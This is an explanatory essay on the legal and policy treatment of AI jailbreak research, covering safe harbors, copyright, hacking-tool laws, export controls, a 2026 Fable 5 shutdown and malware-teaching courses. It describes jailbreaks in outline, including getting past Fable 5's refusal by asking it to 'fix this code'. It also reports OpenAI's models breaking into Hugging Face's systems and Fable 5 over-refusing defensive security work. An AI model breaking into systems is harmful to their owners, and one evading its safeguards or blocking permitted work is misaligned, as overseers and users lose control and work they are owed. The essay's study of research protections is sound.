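Companies can fill part of that gap by promising not to sue. Researchers clearly needed such promises by 2017, when the drone maker DJI responded to a report submitted to its own bug bounty with a letter that cited the hacking statute. In 2022 HackerOne published standard wording that many of its customers adopted. But in 2024 Meta and Anthropic still reserved "sole discretion" to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith, which makes their promises least reliable when the researcher has found something embarrassing.

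### The AI safe-harbor proposal

Companies' promises at that time mostly covered traditional security flaws, such as unauthorised access to accounts. Longpre and colleagues asked AI companies to extend these promises to any behaviour their usage policies prohibit, including jailbreaks.

Under their legal safe harbor, a company would treat good-faith research as authorised, waive the terms that forbid it, and give up claims under the hacking statute and the DMCA. Researchers would have to report flaws promptly, respect privacy and keep details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. Someone other than the company would make the final decision on whether research was done in good faith.

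A technical safe harbor would protect researchers' accounts. Universities or non-profits could approve researchers in advance and give them traceable access keys. Alternatively, a company could hear appeals from suspended researchers and restore the accounts of those it had wrongly penalised. OpenAI responded to a draft of the paper by extending its safe harbor to academic research on model safety, though the new scope was unclear, according to the paper.

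### Why the Copyright Office refused an exemption

Jonathan Weiss petitioned for an exemption under copyright law to get past safeguards and study bias in generative AI. Several academics, HackerOne and an industry group supported him and asked for a wider exemption covering other harmful outputs. The government turned them down in October 2024.

The reasons are in the U.S. Copyright Office's *2024 Section 1201 Registers Recommendation*. Shira Perlmutter, who headed the office, thought the research was socially important and probably did not infringe copyright. But she concluded that the obstacles were the companies' terms and their control of the accounts, rather than section 1201, and that an exemption would change neither the terms nor that control.

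Perlmutter considered each supposed lock in turn. A login is a real lock, but a tester who signs in with a valid password hasn't broken it, even if she means to ignore the terms. A limit on how many requests a user can send isn't a lock, because it only requires the user to refrain from sending more. Safety filters don't control access to a copyrighted work either, because a nearly endless variety of prompts can get past them without a key. Even if the filters did count as locks, Perlmutter thought jailbreak prompts probably didn't count as breaking them.

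This refusal was good news for most jailbreakers because it came with an official opinion that they probably don't need an exemption. The opinion also weakens the argument that a chatbot's classifier resembles the anti-cheating software in the video-game case. However, the opinion doesn't bind a court, and Perlmutter stressed how thin the evidence was, so an exemption would have given researchers more certainty.

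The government was divided on an exemption for AI. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises on these exemptions, supported one modelled on the security-research rule, according to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*. NTIA (2024) complained more generally that companies use digital locks for purposes unrelated to copyright, such as resisting research into flaws. That is fair about section 1201, but Perlmutter had the stronger argument on chatbots. She could even quote Longpre and colleagues, who had written that legal safe harbors don't prevent account suspensions.

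The next round opened in 2026, with petitions due by 24 August. *Policy Pulse* counted four petitions to renew the security-research exemption, with comments due by 28 September, and expected renewal to succeed. Renewal would only preserve the existing rule, so an AI exemption, which *Policy Pulse* had described in May as researchers' main request for this round, would need a new petition and better evidence. An encrypted model inside a car or phone would make a stronger case than a chatbot, because a researcher might have to break the encryption to examine it.

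### HackerOne's promise

HackerOne has since offered companies a version of the legal safe harbor. According to SiliconANGLE's *HackerOne launches Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor* (2026), companies that adopt it agree to treat good-faith AI research as authorised and not to sue over it. They also grant limited exemptions from their terms of service and support a researcher if someone else brings a claim over authorised work. These commitments cover only AI systems the company owns or controls.

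SiliconANGLE named no adopters when it covered the January 2026 launch, and it mentioned no guarantee that accounts would stay open. Anthropic runs its jailbreak programme on HackerOne, so the company is eligible, but some HackerOne customers may not have made the promise, so Petrie would have to check each company's own terms. The third company, which doesn't take jailbreak reports, is the least likely to have adopted the wording.

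*What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026), from disclose.io, found no safe harbor for AI-assisted security research in any of the ten state bills it examined. The bills regulate developers, and one in Michigan would require them to plan for cyberattacks "assisted by a foundation model". That duty would give developers a reason to suspend suspicious accounts before investigating them.

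### Laws against attack tools

Some countries also punish people for making or sharing hacking tools, which matters to anyone who wants to publish code. Section 202c of Germany's criminal code, added in 2007, covers people who prepare to steal or intercept data by making, obtaining or distributing a program designed for that purpose. Security firms feared that it would outlaw the password crackers and network scanners they used every day.

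The Federal Constitutional Court largely removed that fear in 2009. It rejected complaints from a security-company manager, a computer science lecturer and a Linux user because it thought none of them was at risk of prosecution. A program falls under the section only if somebody wrote or altered it for use in crime and there is outward evidence of that purpose. It isn't enough that a criminal could use the program. The accused must also intend to prepare an offence.

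The ruling did not change the German offence of unauthorised access. In January 2024 a court in Jülich fined a programmer €3,000 for accessing a company's database with a password he had found in its software. He had discovered that anyone with the password could access customers' data.

Britain's section 3A, in force since 2008, is broader. It makes it an offence to supply an "article" intending it for use in a computer crime, or believing that such use is likely. An article can be any program or electronic data. Under their guidance, prosecutors consider whether the article was developed solely for crime, whether it is widely available through legitimate channels, and whether it is commonly used for lawful work. This narrows the offence in practice, but prosecutors can change guidance more easily than a court can abandon a ruling.

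Petrie's code probably falls outside the German offence, because she designed it to make chatbots answer questions, not to steal data. A tool that made a company's AI assistant hand over other customers' records would come much closer to the offence. The British wording is a greater concern for her, because a text file of prompts can count as an "article". If some of her 600 prompts produce working malware, a prosecutor could ask whether she believed that a stranger was likely to use them to break into a computer. Her research purpose would count in her favour, as would waiting until the companies had blocked the prompts.

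### Britain's proposed defence

Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 has no defence for security research. Members of the House of Lords proposed adding one to the Crime and Policing Bill but withdrew their amendments after a debate (CyberUp Campaign, *CMA Amendments to Crime and Policing Bill withdrawn at Committee Stage*). In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, promised a defence, and in May 2026 the government included reform of the Act in its plans for a National Security Bill.

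The details disappointed the people who had campaigned for it. The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one* reported, citing people whom officials had briefed, that the defence would cover only the scanning of internet-connected systems, and that researchers would have to stop as soon as they found a flaw. Researchers then couldn't check that the flaw was real, although companies routinely demand proof before they act on a report.

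Only British nationals with accreditation from the UK Cyber Security Council would qualify, and they would have to do the testing themselves. About 300 people have that accreditation. *Policy Pulse* compares them with the country's 69,600 cybersecurity professionals, which gives 0.4%. The true share of researchers is probably lower, because the 69,600 figure covers people employed in the industry and leaves out many hobbyists and academics. The defence also wouldn't protect jailbreakers, because asking a chatbot questions isn't scanning.

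The government reportedly worries that a broad defence would give criminals legal cover. Industry groups say that Germany, France, the Netherlands, Belgium and the United States have less restrictive laws and haven't reported trouble prosecuting criminals. A lack of reported trouble is weak evidence, and the Jülich fine suggests that Germany treats researchers less favourably than the groups imply. Still, the government hasn't publicly cited a criminal who escaped conviction abroad by posing as a researcher.

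The Home Office told The Record that it was still refining the proposal, and the National Security Bill had yet to appear in late July. Some peers proposed a more modest amendment to another bill, on cyber security and resilience, that would require the government to report within a year on whether researchers need a defence. According to *Policy Pulse*, the committee had not reached the amendment by 3 September, with one sitting left. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* shows that the government was still proposing changes to that bill on 19 October.

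### Protecting conduct or protecting people

The British plan depends heavily on who the researcher is, while most of the American protections depend on what the researcher does.

| Protection | What the researcher must do | Who qualifies | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| US copyright exemption | Test in good faith, on a lawfully acquired device or with permission | Anyone | Sharing tools |
| US charging policy | Look for flaws, avoid harm, use the results for security | Anyone | Lawsuits and state prosecutors |
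| HackerOne's AI safe harbor | Test an adopter's AI system in good faith | Anyone | Companies that haven't adopted it |
| Britain's proposed defence | Scan, and stop on finding a flaw | Accredited British nationals | Nearly all other testing |

Credentials are easy to check in advance, and a professional body can take them away. Requiring them makes sense when they guarantee something concrete. For example, the U.S. Copyright Office lets researchers at non-profit universities break the locks on films and e-books to analyse large collections by computer, but the university must keep the copies secure. A chartered title gives no similar assurance about a particular hacking test, since an accredited professional can still be reckless, and requiring one would leave careful hobbyists unprotected. Jen Ellis, who advises the British government on cyber policy, told The Record that tying protection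 to credentials would "criminalise the individual, not the act".

Conduct is harder to judge, because anyone can claim good intentions. But courts often judge intentions, and they can look at whether a researcher reported the flaw quickly, took more data than she needed, or asked for money. The CyberUp Campaign, which wants a broader legal defence in Britain, would have courts consider the balance of harm and benefit, proportionality, intent and competence.

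Belgium has had such a rule in law since 2023. It protects people who test systems without permission if they mean no harm, do no more than necessary and report promptly to the owner and the national cybersecurity agency. They also need the agency's consent before they publish. That would be a serious drawback for Petrie, because to get protection for her testing she would have to let the agency decide whether she could publish her paper.

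Small differences in wording matter too. *Policy Pulse* contrasted model wording from five government agencies, which protects a "good-faith effort to comply", with a Latvian draft whose operative text did not mention intent. Without such a provision, an honest researcher could lose protection over a minor mistake.

So protection from punishment can depend on conduct, at least when a court or prosecutor has time to examine what happened. An AI company's safeguards must allow or block a request within seconds, based on little more than its text. In July 2026, after OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, Hugging Face staff tried to analyse the attack logs with leading commercial models. According to *Policy Pulse*, the models' safeguards blocked the work, and the staff had to use an open-weight model instead. A legal definition of good faith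 would not have helped them, because the companies needed some way to know who was asking.

That is a good reason to use credentials when deciding who gets a model with weaker safeguards, but not when deciding who goes to prison. Approval through universities would suit Petrie, while an appeals process would matter more to people without institutional support.

Petrie would do fairly well under a test of conduct. She reported to every developer, asked for no money and kept the worst answers private. Her weak point is that she ran 600 prompts, and a prosecutor or a company could ask why she needed that many to prove that the jailbreak worked. She could answer that a smaller set would not have shown how widely it worked, but she should get written permission before running more on the hosted models. If a company refuses, she can continue on the open-weight model, where she has no account to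 lose.

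## Export controls and government secrecy requests

Even if every AI company promised not to sue Petrie, a government could still limit whom she tells. Export controls require people to get a government licence before providing certain goods, software or knowledge to foreigners, at home or abroad. American law can treat a technical conversation with a foreign student in Ohio as an export to the student's home country. Governments use these rules to keep dangerous knowledge from hostile states, but the people who repair flaws are often foreigners too, and they need much the same information as attackers. Cryptographers began arguing about this problem almost fifty years before AI companies did.

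### The 1977 warning

In July 1977 the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers received a letter from Joseph Meyer about a symposium it was planning at Cornell University, where several speakers would present new work on encryption. Meyer warned that the speakers and the institute could be prosecuted under the law on arms exports. He gave only his home address, but he turned out to work for the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign governments' codes and protects American ones. The NSA's director, Admiral Bobby Inman, denied that the agency had tried to suppress research. Wallerstein (1982), in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, notes that a Senate committee found that Meyer wrote the letter on his own initiative.

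One of the researchers, Martin Hellman of Stanford, had earlier asked the NSA which topics he should avoid, and its staff wouldn't tell him. Stanford's lawyer thought publishing was legal and, according to Corrigan-Gibbs (2014), promised that the university would defend Hellman, but added that if Hellman lost, "we can't pay your fine and we can't go to jail for you". Because a tenured professor could better withstand a long court case, Hellman presented his two graduate students' papers himself, and the government took no action.

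The NSA had good reason to worry that foreign governments might adopt codes it couldn't break, or notice that their own codes were weak. American equipment also stayed in use for decades, and a published idea could shorten the time it kept the government's secrets safe. Hellman, who wanted to protect everyone else's secrets, replied that businesses now relied so heavily on computers that poor commercial encryption was itself a threat to national security.

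Inman first tried to get a law restricting cryptographic research, which an internal NSA history describes as "dead on arrival". In 1980 a nine-member group that included the NSA's general counsel looked for a compromise. It rejected compulsory review, partly because its members had no security clearances and couldn't judge how much secrecy the country needed. It proposed a system in which both taking part and complying would be voluntary. Authors would send their papers to the NSA when they sent them to a journal, and the agency would reply promptly and explain any objection as far as it could. An author who disagreed could go to a committee of five, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the President's science adviser.

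George Davida, the only dissenter, feared that voluntary review would lead to compulsory review. In 1978 the Patent Office had ordered him to keep secret an encryption device he had invented or face two years in prison, but it backed down after protests.

By 1982 the NSA had read about 46 papers and objected to two, and it settled both cases with everyone's agreement. This review system lasted about a decade. Inman said it "fell apart" because people found so many new uses for cryptography.

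This precedent is encouraging for a government that wants to see jailbreak papers before publication, but the conditions were unusually favourable. Wallerstein pointed out that cryptography had only a few dozen researchers, who published fewer than 100 papers a year, and that the NSA knew the subject well. Far more people look for jailbreaks, and many post them on social media without writing a paper. A review system would mostly receive work from people like Petrie, who were already careful. Secrecy also harms defenders less in cryptography. An organisation can replace a weak code without knowing how the attack on it works, but an AI developer usually has to see a jailbreak method to block it.

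Researchers also had reason to distrust the NSA as a reviewer. In the 1970s the agency wanted the national encryption standard to use a 48-bit key instead of a 64-bit one, and settled for 56 bits. A shorter key makes encryption easier to break for anyone with enough computing power, including the NSA. Inman said publicly in 1979 that the agency had not tampered with the standard, a claim Corrigan-Gibbs calls misleading at best.

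Inman later told Corrigan-Gibbs that foreigners had taken up the new encryption more slowly than he had feared. If he faced the decision again, he said, his main concern would be how quickly researchers could make their systems available to protect American companies and government. Hellman had regrets too, and said he had listened to his ego instead of trying to work out what was right. Inman's view is one man's opinion, though few people were better placed to know what secrecy had gained.

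### Bernstein and Junger

The government stopped trying to control research but kept its export controls. As a doctoral student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein noticed that exporters needed a licence for encryption programs but not for hash functions, which turn a message into a short code of fixed length. He wrote Snuffle, a program that used a hash function to encrypt messages, partly to show that the distinction made no sense. When he asked the State Department whether he could publish it, officials told him he needed a licence for the program, for a plain-English version of it, and for his academic paper. They relented on the paper after he sued in 1995.

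In May 1999 the Ninth Circuit ruled two to one for Bernstein in *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice*, holding that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint, meaning a ban imposed before publication. The majority objected mainly to the power the rules gave officials, who could refuse a licence whenever they thought an export might conflict with national security or foreign policy. Applications had a 90-day limit, but there was no limit once officials had referred a case to the President, and no court could review a refusal. The majority acknowledged a narrow exception for publications that would directly and immediately endanger the country, but the government had not tried to use it.

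The court withdrew the ruling and agreed to rehear the case before a larger panel, but the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, Bernstein argued that the new rules were still too strict, but he lost in 2003 because he lacked standing, the legal right to bring the case.

Peter Junger's problem was closer to Petrie's. He taught a course on computers and the law at Case Western Reserve University in Ohio, and wanted to post encryption programs on his website to show students how computers work. He also worried about whether he could still admit foreign students to his class, according to the ACLU of Ohio's *Junger v. Daley*. In 1997 the Commerce Department told him he needed a licence for four of his five programs. He could export a printed chapter of his textbook containing encryption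 code, but might need a licence to export it as a computer file.

In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The court added that national security can outweigh that protection, but only if the government shows that the harm is real and that its rule would reduce it. The court sent the case back to the lower court without deciding whether the government had shown this, because the government had changed its export rules again.

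Neither case settled whether the US government can require a licence before someone publishes dangerous code. The reasoning in Bernstein's case suggests that a licensing system for jailbreak papers would need narrow grounds for refusal, firm time limits and an appeal to a court to survive a legal challenge. A single order against publishing a method that produces nerve-agent instructions might be easier to defend than a general licensing requirement, because the government could try to prove that the particular paper was dangerous.

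### How a rule against spyware caught vulnerability reports

In December 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement added "intrusion software" to their list of controlled technologies. The arrangement is a voluntary agreement, now among 42 countries, to coordinate controls on arms and on civilian products with military uses. Its members wanted to stop companies from selling spyware to repressive governments.

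The negotiators defined intrusion software as software designed to avoid detection or defeat a computer's protections, and then to take data, change data, or make a program run an outsider's instructions. Most exploits fit this definition, but the negotiators left exploits themselves uncontrolled, apparently to protect researchers. They controlled the systems for creating, delivering and operating intrusion software, and the technical knowledge ("technology") for developing it.

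This caused trouble because a good vulnerability report often explains how to build a working exploit, so that the software's maker can reproduce the problem. That explanation is knowledge for developing intrusion software, and sending it to a maker in another country is an export. Katie Moussouris, the bug-bounty pioneer, later joined the American experts who renegotiated the rule. She writes in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the rule's original wording inadvertently covered vulnerability disclosure and incident response, and threatened defenders with "catastrophic delays".

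In May 2015 the US Commerce Department published a draft rule that would have required a licence to export hacking tools and related knowledge to any country except Canada. It expressly counted private research on how to exploit flaws as controlled knowledge. A company with engineers from several countries could have needed licences to discuss a flaw in its own product. That autumn HP dropped its sponsorship of a phone-hacking contest in Tokyo, and the organiser blamed the difficulty of getting export licences in time. After more than 260 comments, mostly hostile, the department abandoned the draft, and the United States asked the other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement to change the wording of the control behind it.

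In December 2017 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export control agreement, exempted knowledge shared to disclose a vulnerability to those responsible for fixing it or to respond to an attack. The United States adopted its own version in October 2021, which took effect in March 2022. It lets Americans send most controlled hacking tools and knowledge abroad without a licence, unless they are dealing with certain governments or have reason to know that the recipient will break into systems without permission.

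The table shows the effect on an American researcher who has a detailed account of how to build an exploit.

| What the researcher does with it | Under the 2015 draft | Since March 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Posts it for everyone | No licence | No licence |
| Reports it privately to a maker in Germany | Licence | No licence |
| Explains it to an Indian colleague in the same office | Licence | Usually no licence |
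| Sells it to a Chinese government agency | Licence | Licence |

A state can write an export control that spares defenders, at least in its wording. The successful version exempts reporting flaws to people who can fix them, because attackers and defenders can use the same exploit and its contents don't reveal who will use it. Negotiating that version took four years, and the American rule took another four. It is also unclear how much spyware the control stopped. Italy, for example, gave the spyware company Hacking Team a broad export licence and revoked it only in 2016.

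### Why publishing can be easier than reporting privately

The first row of the table is the same in both columns because American export rules generally exclude published information. Information counts as published when the public can get it and pass it on without restriction, as with a journal article, an open conference talk or a post on a public website. A manuscript sent to reviewers also counts if the author intends to make it public. The exclusion protects ordinary science, and requiring a licence to send a foreigner something anyone can download would be nearly pointless. In the 1990s the government did not apply this exclusion to encryption software, which is why Bernstein and Junger needed licences to put their programs online.

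The exclusion for published information can also make the less careful choice easier. Under the 2015 draft, a researcher who found a flaw in a German router could have posted a full account without a licence, even though spies and criminals could read it. She would have needed a licence to warn only the manufacturer, and the flaw would have stayed open while she waited. The 2017 exemption mostly solved this problem for software.

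A jailbreak like Petrie's is probably not intrusion software, because nobody's data leaves the system. A technique that made an AI assistant copy a stranger's files would come closer to meeting the definition.

But if a government controlled jailbreak methods and kept the exclusion for published information, it would recreate the problem of 2015. Petrie could post her method online without asking anyone, but might need a licence to send it to an affected developer in France or explain it to her foreign students. Restricted release would suffer most, because an encrypted file that she shares only with researchers who accept her conditions is unpublished. If the government removed the exclusion, researchers would need permission to publish, and the government would face the objections that the judges raised in Bernstein's case. The rule would therefore need an exemption for reports to developers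 and coordinators from the start.

### Eighteen days of controls on Fable 5

In June 2026 the US government used export law against a jailbroken model rather than the jailbreak itself. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. The same day, it gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a few vetted organisations in Project Glasswing, its programme for defending software.

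On the evening of Thursday 11 June, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called government officials about its researchers' report of getting past Fable 5's safeguards. The Next Web's *100 cybersecurity experts say banning Fable 5 hurts defenders more than hackers* reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, personally took the findings to the Treasury Secretary, the Commerce Secretary and the National Cyber Director. At least five other companies also called officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*.

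Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take down Fable and Mythos, citing an unexplained national security threat. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own employees, could use either model, even inside the United States. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reported that he threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties". Anthropic could not reliably check its customers' nationality immediately, so it shut off both models for everyone. Users lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m.

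Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organised an open letter asking the government to reverse the order. More than 80 security experts had signed it by Sunday, and nearly 150 by Tuesday. They argued that models of this kind were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", and that the reported technique had only produced an ordinary security review of some code. They also thought the best Chinese open-weight models were only months behind.

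SC Media reported criticism of the letter. Davi Ottenheimer, a security veteran who also opposed the government's order, accused some signatories of playing down abilities they had earlier described as a threat. Zack Korman, a founder of an AI security startup, thought the letter contradicted itself and pointed out that most defenders had no access to Mythos. He had a point. If other models could do the same work, defenders lost little when Fable 5 was withdrawn, and according to the letter, Fable 5's safeguards blocked so much security work that people joked about them on launch day. Losing Mythos 5 probably hurt more, but only the Glasswing partners had it. The signatories' better argument was about precedent. If asking a model to fix code is grounds for withdrawing it, every model useful to defenders is at risk.

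On 26 June Lutnick let a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again. He withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, after Anthropic built a classifier to block the reported technique. Fable 5 became available again the next day.

### What each side said about the jailbreak

David Sacks, who co-chairs the President's council of science and technology advisers, gave the administration's side in a post on X on 13 June. He wrote that a trusted partner had found a way past the barrier between Fable 5 and Mythos's unrestricted cyber abilities, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had then refused officials' request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reports that Sacks rejected the defence that the jailbreak was minor, arguing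 that any bypass that let people operate a cyberweapon was serious. He added that the administration had acted reluctantly and wanted to lift the controls once Anthropic had fixed the problem.

Lutnick gave a different reason in his letter, writing that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get to use the models. The news outlet Semafor, citing an unnamed source, reported that the White House also suspected that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic told Semafor that officials had not raised this in their conversations about the jailbreak, and that the company blocks access from inside China.

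Both reasons could be true, but they call for different remedies. Anthropic could address concerns about the jailbreak with a better classifier. If a foreign intelligence service had already got into Mythos, a new classifier on Fable 5 would do very little about it.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the jailbreak as narrow and said it had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. The company later tested weaker models on the same material and found that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same flaws. In one case, Fable 5 had also written code that showed how to exploit a flaw. The company did not mention this on 12 June but acknowledged it on 30 June. All eight weaker models that the company named could produce the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku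 4.5, one of its small, cheap models.

Anthropic also showed the Amazon report to Moussouris, who believed she was the only outside expert to have read it. According to her, the researchers took open-source code with known flaws, and new code with planted flaws, and asked the models to review it for security problems. Fable 5 refused. The researchers then asked for the code to be fixed, and used several manual steps to turn the results into scripts that test whether a repair works. Moussouris thinks this is normal defensive work, not a jailbreak. She suggested printing T-shirts calling the words "fix this code" a munition, as protesters had done with encryption code in the 1990s.

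She also argued that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour without making the model worse at defence. Anthropic's new classifier is evidence that she was partly wrong, but it also raises more false alarms, which is the kind of drawback she predicted.

Moussouris is a good witness, though Anthropic chose her. She helped write the international standards on vulnerability disclosure and sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee, so she had some reason not to offend either side. Her account and the tests on weaker models suggest that the jailbreak was too minor to justify shutting the models down worldwide. The administration could reply that it had to decide within a day about one of the most capable hacking models, and that Anthropic could have paused the model for a weekend while both sides read the report.

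Outsiders can't fully check either account. Neither Amazon nor Anthropic has published the report. The government hasn't published its own assessment or any evidence that people linked to China reached Mythos. Anthropic hasn't released the prompts and answers from its tests on weaker models. The public also doesn't know all the companies that called officials, or what those companies told them.

In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export-control bureau, told a House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. When members asked who had done the analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, another part of the Commerce Department. According to S&P Global (2026), he also said that other departments had not reviewed the order and that the law didn't require them to.

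### Whether using a chatbot is an export

The order's legal basis was also doubtful. An export normally means that something controlled, such as a machine, a program's source code or technical knowledge, reaches a foreigner. Fable 5's users receive its answers but not its weights, the numbers that make up the model. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the department had published three opinions, in 2009, 2011 and 2014, that treated remote use of software as outside the export rules. Congress was considering a bill to bring remote access under those rules, which suggests that some lawmakers thought the department lacked the power to do so.

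The department's best argument is that people can copy much of a model's ability by collecting its answers in bulk and training another model on them. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* responds that engineers can sometimes reconstruct source code from a finished program, yet the rules don't treat giving the finished program to a foreigner in the United States as an export. The comparison is persuasive on the existing rules, but it doesn't show that bulk copying is harmless. Lutnick also relied on a rule about military intelligence users in particular countries to restrict all foreigners, including Canadians. A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, a week before he withdrew the controls.

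The same essay suggests that Anthropic might have relied on the exclusion for published material. That seems optimistic, because anyone could buy access to Fable 5 but nobody outside the company could copy and share the model. The exclusion fits open-weight models much better. If the American government issues an order against a hosted model, foreign spies can therefore still download a slightly weaker open-weight model, while people who used the hosted model for defense lose access to it.

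Amazon published nothing, but its private report still led to the withdrawal of a product with a huge number of users. Someone in Petrie's position may now hesitate to tell the government about a jailbreak if she only wants it fixed, and developers have a new reason to keep reports away from officials. This is bad for proposals that depend on governments hearing about jailbreaks early. Anthropic and its partners are drafting their severity scale partly to give governments an agreed standard for when to act. Senator Mark Warner said in CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat* that some restrictions on exporting AI models may be justified, but he wanted Congress to set predictable rules for testing and approving models. Clear rules would probably encourage reporting more than any promise of restraint, because a finder could tell in advance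 what her report might lead to.

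## Whether teaching attack methods creates attackers

Petrie can withhold a prompt from her paper until a company blocks it, but the thirty students in her course will still know how to attack AI models after every prompt they practised on has stopped working. Antivirus companies raised much the same concern in 2003, when a Canadian university announced that it would teach students to write computer viruses. The dispute produced many angry comments but very little data, and universities went on to teach hacking.

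### Sixteen students in Calgary

In spring 2003 the University of Calgary announced a course called Computer Viruses and Malware (malicious software). John Aycock, an assistant professor, would teach it that autumn to fourth-year computer science students. IT World Canada reported that sixteen were expected to enrol. Universities in the United States and Europe had already run courses on the subject, according to ITBusiness.ca, but Calgary's students would write malware themselves. Aycock thought anyone who wants to stop viruses should be able to write one.

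Two closely linked groups of antivirus professionals condemned the plan in a joint statement quoted by eWeek. "It is simply not necessary to write new viruses", they argued, because students could dissect existing ones. A student could also write a safe program that shows how an infection gets in without copying itself. Jan Hruska, the chief executive of the antivirus company Sophos, said virus writers need not apply to him for a job because "You are of no use to us." *College Hacking Course Kindles Fiery Debate* (Gaudin, 2003) reports that Trend Micro, another antivirus company, also refused to hire Aycock's students.

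The boycott was an odd remedy. If the graduates really were dangerous, keeping them out of honest security jobs would hardly make them safer.

The university defended the course in a statement to InformationWeek (*University Defends Virus-Writing Class*), saying that anyone who claims to be able to fight a virus but couldn't write one is "either uninformed or trying to mislead". Its spokesman, Dan Seneker, told Gaudin that nobody would spend $40,000 on a degree and wait years for one course in order to turn criminal. Seneker's argument was better, because people who want to do harm have quicker ways to learn. But it doesn't address students who enrol with good intentions and then get curious. Bill Murray, of the security firm TruSecure, was thinking of such students when he told InformationWeek that undergraduates are not known for resisting temptation.

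In *Creating a Secure Computer Virus Laboratory*, Aycock and Barker (2004) described the precautions for a university course on computer viruses. They based their first draft of the laboratory rules on those for handling dangerous germs, but argued that technical barriers can't stop a student who does the work somewhere else. They therefore spent about a fifth of the course on law and ethics, all of it before any student entered the laboratory. Students had to sign an agreement drafted by the university's lawyers, and those who refused could transfer to another course without penalty. Students worked in pairs, and a computer stayed locked until both partners had logged in, so a student who wanted to misuse it needed an accomplice.

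The laboratory for Aycock's virus course had one door, two cameras and no connection to any outside network. No one could carry a phone or disk across a line of bright tape on the floor, and Aycock made sure his students saw him leave his own phone behind. Students had to design every virus so that it would not work outside the laboratory or after December 2003. When the course ended, technicians wiped the disks, and the department locked the camera images and signed agreements in its safe.

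These were good precautions against a virus getting out by accident, but they could do much less to stop students from misusing what they had learned. Pete Lindstrom, an analyst, asked InformationWeek whether the university planned to "erase the student's brains" as well as the disks. Only the agreement and the teaching on law and ethics addressed his worry, and Aycock and Barker acknowledged that they had not yet measured whether such safeguards worked.

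In 2005 Aycock added a second course, which he described in *Teaching Spam and Spyware at the University of C@1g4ry*. Applicants needed good grades, and a committee judged their essays on why they wanted to take the course. He paired each attack with a defence. In the first assignment, students wrote spyware that captured the password for an invented bank's website. In the second, they swapped programs and wrote software that had to detect and remove every classmate's spyware. They did the same with a bulk mailer and a spam filter.

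The industry responded more favorably this time, according to EDUCAUSE's *University Offers Spam and Spyware Writing Course*. Steve Purdham, chief executive of the filtering company SurfControl, wanted engineers who already knew how spam worked, but Pete Simpson of Clearswift thought the course would tempt students to misuse their skills. The change may partly reflect which companies reporters asked, because the antivirus firms remained opposed. *Controversial course teaches spyware writing* (Gaudiano, 2006) reported that representatives of McAfee and Sophos had vowed never to hire Aycock's students.

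### George Ledin's course at Sonoma State

George Ledin, a professor at Sonoma State University, argued in a 2005 essay that computer science students should study viruses in circulation and program their own. He compared this to clinical experience for surgeons. He taught such a course in spring 2007. Schneier (2007) reported with approval in *Teaching Viruses and Worms* that no student wrote a virus as a class project and no new malware escaped.

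Nobody wrote a virus in the course described in that report, so the course can't show that writing viruses in class is safe. By August 2008, though, Ledin's students were building working malware on a closed network. *This Bug Man Is a Pest* (Kushner, 2008) describes one student who ran a program that recorded every keystroke on his machine and another who flooded a bulletin board with messages from fake users. Managers at some security companies again vowed not to hire the students. One former student was by then a consultant to a government defence agency.

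Ledin was also angry at the antivirus companies, which he thought had kept the subject to themselves. In *Malware How-to's Part of Computer Science Class* (Patrizio, 2008), he said computing professionals knew too little about malware, and compared them to a doctor who left every decision to the drug companies. Randy Abrams, of the antivirus company ESET, agreed that they knew too little about security but denied that writing a virus would teach them about it. He said writing one was easy enough that a student who couldn't do it after the first few courses probably shouldn't be at college.

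Abrams meant this as a reason not to waste class time. It also weakens the industry's case for alarm, because teaching a skill that any competent student already has can't be very dangerous.

### Understanding an attack and building one

Richard Ford and William Allen are the most useful critics of having students write malware, because they taught a malware course at the Florida Institute of Technology without it. In *Malware teaching considered harmful?* (2008), they argued that defenders need to understand viruses but don't need to have written one to do so. For example, students can learn how a virus hides by writing a harmless program that intercepts the operating system's messages in the same way. Their students signed a promise not to write malware, did well in exams and caused no known incidents.

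Supporters of the Calgary method reply that people learn a technique properly only by making it work. Students can read about what a defence is meant to stop, but trying to beat it shows them where it fails. Reg Sawilla, who took Aycock's course and went to work for a Canadian defence research agency, told Gaudiano that having written malware helped him judge whether the solutions he proposed would work.

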